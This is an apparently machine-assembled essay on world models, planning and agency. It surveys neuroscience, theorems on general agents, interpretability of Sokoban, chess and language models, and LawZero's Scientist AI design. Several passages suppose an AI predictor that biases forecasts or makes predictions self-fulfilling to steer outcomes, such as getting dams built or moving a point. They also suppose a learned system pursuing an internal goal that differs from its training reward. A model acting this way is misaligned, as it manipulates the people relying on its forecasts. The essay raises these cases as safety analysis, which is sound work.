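If the next choice didn't change, the rat might still be planning with theta sweeps, so the researchers would need to disrupt those separately. The honeycomb maze offers a simpler test. Experimenters could raise the two platforms and hold the rat back for a few seconds before letting it choose. If the rat is comparing its options, its sweeps should start to alternate between the two platforms, rather than keep pointing to the goal as they would if they only signalled its direction.

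Researchers could look for signs that animals evaluate the routes they replay by recording simultaneously from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions. Jensen and colleagues predict that after a replay, prefrontal activity will shift in favour of the replayed route if the route turned out better than expected, and against it if worse.

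## World models and planning in systems trained to pursue goals

The rats in the eight-arm maze often chose well without any visible sign of simulating the arm they chose. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks claimed much more generally that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the room again doesn't need to store a description of it, let alone simulate it. *General agents contain world models* grants that later engineering has largely supported Brooks, since model-free reinforcement learning has produced systems that handle a wide range of tasks. But a system built without a world model may still have learned one during training.

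Before Brooks, the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby had tried to prove that regulators need models. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure. This seems to imply that a good thermostat must contain a model of the weather.

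Conant and Ashby's proof shows only that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same state in the same way, where success means making outcomes as predictable as possible. They call this pattern of responses a model. Suppose that closing a valve keeps the water in a tank at a constant level however hard it rains. A regulator that always keeps the valve closed is successful and very simple, but it contains no information about the rain. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes John Wentworth's criticism that Conant and Ashby's title and summary are perhaps the most misleading in mathematics.

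Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, defend a similar idea in a different way. They show that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret the agent as having a model, even if no model is apparent inside it. This is a looser sense of "having a model", and it doesn't establish that the agent could use one to look ahead.

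### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models*, published as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), gives a stronger result. It starts from an agent's performance, which researchers can measure, and derives what the agent must have learned.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always knows which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. An accurate estimate of P for every combination of s, a and s′ is a world model in the full sense, because it predicts what each action would do.

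A goal is a set of states or actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form sequences, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and the number of goals in a sequence is its *depth*, n. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of actions, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot should find the engineer.

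The agent is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside. It requires only that, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the agent's maximum *failure rate* relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time.

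Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can see what such an agent would do for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate (δ) of zero, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1 at a depth of 51 and √(0.5 / 200) = 0.05 at a depth of 201. Even a poor agent must encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. If δ is 0.9, so that the agent may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is still at most 0.1 at a depth of 501.

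The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at a depth of 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability. A very competent agent can therefore have almost no information about unlikely outcomes.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues. Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup on 70 per cent of its attempts, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer gives the robot a choice between two tasks:

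- press a green button, then try ten times to pick up the cup and succeed at most r times
- press a red button, then try ten times and succeed more than r times.

When r is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so a perfect agent presses the red button. When r is 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62, so it presses the green one. The observer can infer from this switch that the robot's success rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without watching it pick up a cup. Repeating this for every state, action and result produces a complete model. A less competent robot may press the wrong button when the two chances are close, which makes the estimate less precise.

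This also counters part of Brooks's argument. The robot must press a button before it tries to pick up the cup, so it can't get the answer by looking at the world. If it could practise first, it could count its successes and then choose. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will need to learn as they go in domains where nobody can learn a good model in advance. The theorem therefore weakens Brooks's argument when an agent must do well at new tasks without practice, but much less when the agent can keep looking and correcting itself.

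The proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of goals, not every possible one. One could object that these goals are bets on how often something will happen, so an agent that is good at them unsurprisingly knows the odds. But ordinary tasks often include a bet too. The maintenance robot, for example, has to bet on whether the repair or the search for an engineer is more likely to work.

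Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that simpler bets are enough. Suppose the arm succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and the robot can bet on one success or on several failures in a row. It should prefer three failures (a 34 per cent chance) to one success, but one success to four failures (24 per cent). From these two choices, an observer can infer that the arm's success rate is between about 28 and 32 per cent.

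### An imperfect agent and a short-sighted one

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make them more competent. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about δ. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. As agents became able to handle deeper goals, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, consistent with the theorem. This is encouraging for using the method on real agents, which always have weaknesses, although a 20-state environment is tiny.

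The result depends on the agent pursuing goals that take more than one step. According to a second theorem in the same paper, if an agent pursues only outcomes that must come about immediately after its first action, nobody can recover the transition probabilities from its policy, even if the agent is perfect. To choose between two buttons, for instance, such an agent only has to know which is more likely to turn on a light. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. Simple agents may therefore need no world model, which fits the earlier examples of animals that pursue the goal in front of them.

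### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows the state of the environment. Cifuentes drops both assumptions.

An agent that sometimes chooses at random reveals less about its environment, so the guarantee is weaker. For a perfect agent and a transition with a probability of 0.5, the error bound at a depth of 51 is about 0.18 rather than 0.1. Cifuentes's proof also requires δ to be less than 0.5. Otherwise, the agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin to choose between the two alternatives, which would reveal nothing about its environment.

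The theorem also holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. This is surprising, because such an agent seems unable to learn how the states are connected. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, which the agent may reach without realising it. After the first action, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, since it will eventually reach the right state and there is no deadline. The only difficult decision is which alternative to bet on, which requires knowing the true odds.

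Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If everything always looks the same, an agent can achieve every achievable goal of this kind while knowing nothing about the underlying states. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The extension therefore lends weaker support to the idea that real agents, which have limited senses and time, must model the world behind their observations.

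An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt concerns changes to the environment rather than to the goal. According to *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, the basic idea is that an agent that keeps achieving what it values despite disturbances must have learned what causes what. This takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together. An agent can predict both without knowing which one triggers the other, but if someone cuts the wire to one of them, the agent will need to know this to predict whether the other still comes on.

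### Planning in a network that plays Sokoban

The theorems don't show how an agent uses what it has learned, so researchers have to examine particular systems to find out. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

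The network has no explicit world model and learned to play by model-free training over 250 million moves. It stores a set of numbers in memory for each square of the board and updates them three times before every move. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires prediction, evaluation and choice, but the predictions needn't come from an explicit world model.

The researchers first used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, if either would happen. The probes were much more accurate with the network's activity than with only the board, so the network had already computed a good deal about its own future moves. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from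 boxes to targets.

The routes sometimes changed before the player had moved far. In one puzzle, the network seemed to try an obvious route, find that it was blocked and replace it with a longer one. Making the player wait for five steps gave the network 15 extra updates, and the routes became better predictions of its later actions. At about the point in training when the probes became reliable, extra thinking time also began to help the network solve more puzzles.

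These observations suggest planning, but the routes could be a by-product of decisions the network makes in some other way. Bush and colleagues therefore designed puzzles with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that the short route disappeared from its apparent plan and the first step pointed towards the long one. As a control, they made random changes of a similar size. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

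| Layer altered | Player's route | Player's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

When the researchers changed the route inside the network, its behaviour usually changed to match. This kind of evidence is missing for rats. The evidence that the network evaluates its routes is less direct, because it comes mostly from examples in which the network replaced a bad route with a better one.

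### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the process in another network of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of the channels store parts of routes. For example, in a channel for moving right, a high number on a square means a box there will be pushed right.

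The network starts short pieces of route at the boxes and the targets. With each update, fixed connections extend these pieces by a few squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps so that another route can form. If a box could go in two directions, the two routes suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes remained active.

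Erasing what the network had stored in the 59 route channels reduced its success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. The larger number of route channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them reduced success by 41.3 per cent. Multiplying the strength of the connections that extend routes by 1.4 allowed the network to solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

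The connections that extend a route encode where a box will end up after each push, so they are part of a model of how the world changes. The network learned this model without anyone building one in. The routes it constructs depend on the results of moves it hasn't made, so it looks ahead in all but the strictest sense. It doesn't, however, simulate one complete board after another, as a conventional planning program might.

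The network works backwards from the targets as well as forwards from the boxes, so its search depends on where the boxes are supposed to go. The weather model AIFS has no preferred weather from which to work backwards, and this difference matters for agency.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They interpret the numbers in its route channels as a rough measure of how good each move is. This measure differs from the training reward. The network lost 0.1 points for each step during training, but the numbers don't reflect a route's length. The network favours shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. The difference was harmless here, but it shows that a system's internal standard can't simply be inferred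 from its reward.

Bush and colleagues found that the network could plan around walls that appeared or disappeared and handle extra boxes. But its connections encode what a push does, so it would probably need retraining if pushing a box to the right suddenly moved the box down. In terms of the causal test for agents, the network can adapt to many new situations without retraining, but perhaps not to new consequences of its actions.

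### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found look-ahead in the neural network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with a separate search through possible moves, but they switched off the search and studied the network alone. The network processes a position once, in 15 layers, and gives a probability to each legal move, so any look-ahead has to take place within those layers.

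"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker network couldn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's destination should affect whether it moves the knight.

The researchers tested this with *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position, recorded the network's activity and copied the part for one square into its processing of the original position. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the player's second move would end reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, which would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the most important of the other squares had an average effect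 of 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carries information from the destination of the second move back to the destination of the first. The connection is a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, and removing it reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy. They chose positions where look-ahead was likely to help and did not claim that the network uses it in every position.

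*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, although the evidence for the fourth was weak and the results depended heavily on the type of position. In some puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network can compare alternatives rather than just follow one familiar sequence.

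However, the network doesn't always play the move that its look-ahead supports. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) identified 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles. In one of them, cutting the connection from the second move to the first reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8 per cent to 1.0 per cent. So the simulation affected the output but didn't determine the choice.

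Most of the neglected moves involved sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. When they altered the network's activity to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the neglected puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let it solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safety was sometimes useful.

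They also ruled out the possibility that the network had been trained to prefer the wrong move. Training uses a search to set how much weight the network should give each move, and on these puzzles the search gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of the weight on average. The network probably works out the right move but plays a safer one, because playing safe works well in ordinary games and the habit carries over to unusual positions where it doesn't.

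### From competence to a model, but not back

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent at a broad enough range of long goals, its policy contains a world model. It doesn't follow that the agent runs the model forward. In principle, a table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without simulating anything. An observer could extract the transition probabilities from the table, just as from the robot's choice of button. The Sokoban and chess studies show that some trained networks do look ahead, but the theorem doesn't imply that they must.

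The theorem implies that a system without an accurate world model can't be competent at a broad range of long goals. This supports a narrower version of the necessity claim, that general agents need world models. It doesn't support the claim that all agents need them, because the thin definition of an agent requires neither breadth nor long goals. It also doesn't support the claim that agents need look-ahead.

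The converse, that any system with a world model is an agent, doesn't follow either, just as knowing the streets doesn't make someone a taxi driver. In the theorem, the goal is a separate input to the policy, much as the cost of a flood was separate from the reservoir operator's river model.

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two other kinds of inference. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a policy and a model to work out the goal. Their theorem uses a policy and its goals to recover the model. Each inference needs two of the three, so a model alone is not enough to find a goal or a policy.

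Finding a world model in a network trained only to predict is not evidence that the network has goals, although it may have acquired them in some other way. Someone could extract the world model from a competent agent and save its transition probabilities in a file. The file would be as accurate as the agent's own model, but it would not pursue any goal unless someone supplied one and attached a planner.

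## The case that a pure predictor has no goals

A file of transition probabilities has no goals, but it does nothing until someone reads it. A *pure predictor* is a better test case because it uses what it has learned to produce answers. Its developers train it only to make its predictions match the data, and they don't reward it for the effects of those predictions. The following argument concludes that such a system need not have goals.

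1. A training loss that scores only accuracy favours no outcome in the world.
2. Reducing that loss can require an arbitrarily rich model of the world.
3. Training that rewards a rich model and favours no outcome can produce the model without producing a goal.
4. Therefore, a rich world model can exist without goals.

The conclusion is only that such a model *can* exist, so one clear example would establish it, but that example wouldn't show that every pure predictor lacks goals. The Sokoban network learned an internal standard that differed from its reward, and a predictor might similarly learn a goal that its training never rewarded.

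### What the loss favours

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a system's outputs fit the data, and training adjusts the system to make it smaller. For probabilities, a common choice is the logarithmic loss, −ln q, where q is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. If a flood has a true probability of p and the predictor gives it a probability of q, the average loss is

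−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q equals p. Suppose p is 0.3. A forecast of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.76 for a forecast of 0.1. Exaggerating the danger and playing it down both increase the loss, so training gives the predictor no reason to do either.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier trained with this loss has no goal, but that one trained to give double weight to one class has a preference. In the flood example, doubling the weight on floods moves the best forecast from p to 2p/(1 + p), for example from 0.3 to 0.46. This is a bias, but it is odd to call it a preference about floods, because a forecaster that raises too many alarms isn't trying to cause or prevent anything. The extra weight reflects the view of the forecaster's designers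 that missing a flood is worse than a false alarm.

However, the loss is not entirely neutral, because it is lower when events are more predictable. Even a perfect forecaster has an average loss of 0.69 on a fair coin toss, but only 0.06 on an event with a probability of 0.01. A predictor that could make the world more predictable would therefore get a better score. This makes no difference when the data are historical records, because the predictor's outputs can't change them. The first premise is true only if predictions can't affect the data used to score them.

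### Whether accurate predictors model the world

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a common reason for thinking that accuracy requires a model. Memorising facts one at a time is much less efficient than learning a general principle, such as Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration.

In the classic experiment, described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. After training on randomly generated games, it almost never predicted an illegal move. The researchers could use probes to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered this internal board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

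Othello-GPT is close to a clear example of a predictor without goals. It was trained on random games in which the players weren't trying to win, so it had no winning strategy to imitate. It learned to track the board and how moves change it, but nothing in its training favoured black over white. The world it modelled is tiny, though, and has exact rules.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always predicted legal turns, even though the street map implied by their predictions included streets that don't exist. On ordinary routes, a faulty map could give the same answers as a correct one, but when the researchers forced occasional detours, the networks were much worse at reaching the destination.

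A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap in physics. A network learned to predict planetary orbits accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. It had apparently learned patterns that worked for orbits without learning Newtonian mechanics.

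These failures show that a low loss is weak evidence of a rich model. They don't refute the second premise, which is only that accuracy can require such a model. A network tested on enough detours would need a better map. The failures also don't suggest that the networks had goals, since errors in a map don't make it any more like a desire.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models are a harder case because what they write now can depend on a word they have yet to write. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

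*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and only then find a rhyme, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

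To trace the process, Lindsey and colleagues built a partial copy of the model out of 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The intervention worked only at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the features.

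Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't a pure predictor, because Anthropic also trained it as an assistant. Testing whether that training explains the result requires *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models and models trained to follow instructions.

They used a simpler method than Anthropic's. They recorded a model's average activity at the end of lines rhyming with, say, "sick" and at the end of lines rhyming with "pain". They then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the model's activity at a single token near the end of a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. The method worked less well on the base models that were worst at rhyming.

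The planned rhyme also affected the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues took second lines the models had written, removed the last word, and had the models complete them without seeing the first line. The models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. In another test, changing the noun a model was about to give as its answer changed whether it first wrote "a" or "an". These effects were stronger in larger models and those trained to follow instructions, but base models showed them too, so assistant training can't fully explain them.

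Other studies differ on how far the planning goes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the rhymes of larger Qwen-3 models by amplifying features for a new rhyme. But when the models finished the altered lines without this amplification, they returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, so the middle of the line apparently hadn't fixed the new ending. This is compatible with Maar and colleagues' result, because the middle of a line can make one rhyme more likely without ruling out another.

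*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for Anthropic's planning site in open models and found no effect at the line break. However, it searched for features that help write a rhyming word, so it could have missed a plan stored in another form. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break in only two of the models they tested, but they could change the rhyme in all of them by intervening at the last word of the first line. The plan's location probably varies between models.

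### Planning, or predicting a planner

Poets often choose a rhyme before they finish a line, so someone predicting a poet's next word should consider which rhyme the poet has in mind. Suppose that poets who start with the carrot line end the next one with "rabbit" 70 per cent of the time and "habit" 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the word "like" comes next in 80 per cent of the "rabbit" lines but only 10 per cent of the "habit" lines. The probability of "like" is then

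(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.59

If we rule out "rabbit", the probability of "like" falls to 0.1. Once "like" has appeared, the probability of "rabbit" rises from 0.7 to 0.56/0.59, or about 0.95. A system that only predicted poets would therefore represent both endings in advance, use them to predict the words in between, and gradually seem to settle on one. The researchers found something much like this.

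The experiment with "green" doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. A system aiming for "green" would write towards it, but so would a system that expected the line to end in "green", because that expectation would make the words that usually lead there more probable.

The rhyme studies are good evidence of something close to look-ahead, since a representation of a later word affects the word being written now. They are weaker evidence of planning in the sense that requires evaluation. The models might rank "rabbit" above "habit" because it is a better rhyme, or just because a writer is more likely to use it.

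An unfinished poem full of failed rhymes could help to separate these possibilities. An accurate predictor should expect the next rhyme to fail too, while a system with the goal of rhyming should rhyme anyway. Researchers could compare a base model with its assistant version on such poems, though a base model might also rhyme because it overestimated the poet's skill.

### What changes when a predictor learns to act

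*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison between base models and models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people are likely to prefer. The RLHF models were consistently worse at predicting text, including conversations similar to those used to train them as assistants. Further training on the test material didn't close the gap.

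The RLHF models were better at predicting their own text. On average, they gave their most likely next token a probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60 of an RLHF model's 100 answers to a prompt. These repeated phrases often came in the same order, with more varied text between them. The RLHF models' internal activity also contained more information about the next few tokens than the base models' did.

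Li and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may be fundamental. An agent carrying out a long task needs to rely on what it will do later, so it benefits from narrowing its options. A predictor has to preserve real uncertainty. A traffic forecaster, for example, has to allow for every route drivers might take, while a driver has to pick one.

Li and colleagues tested only a few models and one kind of training, so the loss of predictive accuracy they found could be a side effect of RLHF rather than a result of agency. Their evidence doesn't prove that base models have no goals, but it supports the view that learning to predict is different from learning to act successfully, even when both produce text. They propose that a general system might combine an agent with a separate world model, instead of relying on the agent for both jobs.

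### LawZero's account of agency

LawZero's Scientist AI takes this separation much further. Its designers want a system that understands agents without being one. They start from the three properties on which they base agency, which they call "pillars":

- *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
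- *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and favour behaviour that leads to them. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing.
- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that weakening any one pillar greatly reduces the danger. A brilliant system with goals can't affect the world if it has no affordances, and a system with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them for any particular end. LawZero plans to limit both affordances and goals, so that if one restriction fails, the other still helps.

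Look-ahead fits most naturally under the pillar of intelligence, rather than as a pillar of its own, because it is a way of reasoning with what a system knows. On this account, look-ahead makes a system with goals more of an agent, but it doesn't give goals to a system that has none. LawZero must therefore reject the claim that look-ahead is sufficient for agency.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that a system needs a persistent internal state to keep track of its goals. They therefore want the Scientist AI to start afresh with each question and always give the same answer to the same question. This would stop it from carrying a plan in memory from one question to the next, but a goal could in principle still persist if training built it into the network's fixed parameters.

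### Marking who said what

Ordinary text is a risky source of knowledge for a pure predictor, because people write with goals. A network trained to continue human text learns how people persuade, deceive and protect themselves. The network doesn't have to share these goals, but it can act on them when someone uses it to generate text.

LawZero's solution is *contextualization*, which labels the training data to separate facts from *communication acts*. Measurements, proven theorems and the results of running code count as facts. Almost everything else is labeled as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the false sentence "the Earth is flat" could become a true record that a flat-Earth society made this claim in 2025.

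If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a conventional language model would become more likely to repeat them, while the Scientist AI would learn more about the people who make them. It would treat the shape of the Earth as a *latent variable*, something it can't observe directly but infers because it helps explain the data. The design requires the system to consider a claim's truth as one possible reason someone made it.

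For example, suppose a drug has an even chance of working. An independent laboratory reports success 90 per cent of the time if the drug works and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The manufacturer also reports success 90 per cent of the time if the drug works, but 60 per cent if it doesn't. A positive report from the laboratory raises the probability that the drug works to 90 per cent, but the same report from the manufacturer raises it only to 60 per cent.

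Contextualization keeps information about agents. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that the Scientist AI should retain everything it needs to predict the next word as well as a language model can. Someone could still ask it what a liar would say. The labels are meant to keep it from giving the liar's answer when asked whether something is true.

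It is unclear whether this will work. The paper specifies what contextualization has to achieve but gives no complete method. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the data would be communication acts, so the system would see few examples of plain facts about politics or personal relationships. Bengio and colleagues expect it to generalise because one fact can explain what many people say, but they present this as an assumption that experiments should test.

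### Consequence invariance

Better data would not be enough if training rewarded the effects of predictions. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer trying to predict the World Cup. The player could predict that Brazil will lose, then make the prediction come true by deliberately playing badly.

*Consequence invariance* is the requirement that training not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. It is supposed to remove any incentive for the predictor to influence events. The developers fix the dataset before training, and each update depends only on how well the predictions fit the evidence. They also can't release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turn out best, since that could favour a version that influenced events. If they record what happened after a release, they can use the records only in a new dataset for a separate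 training run.

The system can still predict consequences, including those of its own answers. LawZero defines "caring" about consequences, in a minimal sense, as having outputs that those consequences influence in some way. That definition is too broad if it includes predicted consequences. A forecaster who honestly predicts how investors will react to a forecast has to take their reaction into account, but needn't prefer one reaction to another.

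Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, based on exchanging futures that are equally likely given what the system knows in advance. In one of their examples, a point moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. If the system forecasts a step to the right with any probability between 0.25 and 0.75, the forecast causes the point to move right with exactly that probability. All these forecasts are accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to give.

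A predictor with the goal of moving the point to 10 could forecast a 0.75 chance of a step to the right whenever the point was to the left of 10, and a 0.25 chance whenever it was to the right. An invariant predictor couldn't do this, because it has to treat left and right as mirror images. If it forecasts a 0.75 chance of a step to the right at position 5, it must forecast a 0.75 chance of a step to the left at −5, which pushes the point away from 10. It could still pull the point towards zero, because that pattern is symmetric.

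A real predictor would rarely be perfectly invariant, because any asymmetric error breaks the invariance. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must not favour a predictor over its mirror image. They acknowledge that this is hard to check from a system's behaviour. They also prove, under further assumptions, that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

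### An estimator and a generator

A system that only outputs probabilities can't come up with a new theory. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore divide the Scientist AI into an *estimator*, which estimates the probability of statements, and a *generator*, which proposes hypotheses, explanations and lines of reasoning. Only the estimator has to be neutral. They compare this to proof checking, where a reliable checker can make use of an untrusted prover's work.

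For example, someone might ask whether a bridge is likely to collapse. The generator could produce the hypothesis that corrosion has weakened a cable, and the estimator would assign probabilities to the corrosion and to a collapse with and without it. In the July 2026 version, which calls the two parts the Explainer and the Predictor, the system can average its answers over several sets of such hypotheses.

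The comparison with proofs is limited because a checker that can reject an invalid proof may still not detect that an important hypothesis is missing. If the generator left out corrosion, the answer could be misleadingly reassuring even if all its other suggestions were sound. A large difference between the estimator's answers with and without the generator's help might reveal some omissions.

In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories that explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses them to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues compared the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and the inference machine to the skill of playing well, which takes a large network. In the March 2026 design, much of the world model is instead implicit in the estimator, and the generator's questions make parts of it explicit. The estimator's neutrality therefore matters more, because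 people can inspect only those parts.

LawZero plans to train the estimator from random initial settings instead of starting with an existing language model, which may already have learned to imitate human goals. If a finished Scientist AI worked as intended, it would be a counterexample even to the narrower sufficiency claim, because it could simulate the effects of its own answers without preferring any of them. The work is still in progress, so for now it is a detailed proposal for such a counterexample.

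### Goals as the best explanation

Dennett's account of intentional systems suggests a different objection. On that account, a system has a goal whenever attributing one is the best way to predict its behaviour, however its developers trained it. Suppose a base model continues the record of a game between two chess grandmasters. The easiest way to predict the model's next move may be to assume that it is trying to win.

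But if the record lists the players as beginners, the same model should predict blunders. The goal of winning and the skill of the moves both come from the players in the record. In both cases, the model's predictions fit the text. One could call accuracy the model's goal, in the thin sense that a weather forecaster has one, but that doesn't imply a preference about who wins.

This reply is weaker if software plays the predicted moves in a real game, because the model and the software together then steer the game towards a win, at least while the text describes a grandmaster. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a predictive model can behave like an agent by imitating people who have goals. The claim that a pure predictor has no goals is therefore most defensible when it covers only the predictor itself, which assigns probabilities, and not every system that people build from it.

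Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system shows a behavioural sign of intention when it reliably produces an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never produce, a test that fits well with Dennett's approach. Suppose a predictor estimates flood risk for 20 towns, and its errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. The probability that all 20 estimates are too high is about one in a million. If high estimates lead towns to build dams, a predictor that reliably overestimated the risk for all 20 might seem to have the goal of getting dams built.

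But a faulty dataset that exaggerates floods could produce the same pattern. To tell the difference, researchers could test the predictor on towns where a high estimate makes people move away instead of building a dam, and include this fact in the question. If the predictor wanted dams, its estimates for these towns should be too low. If they were still too high, faulty data would be the better explanation.

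## How a predictor could come to steer outcomes

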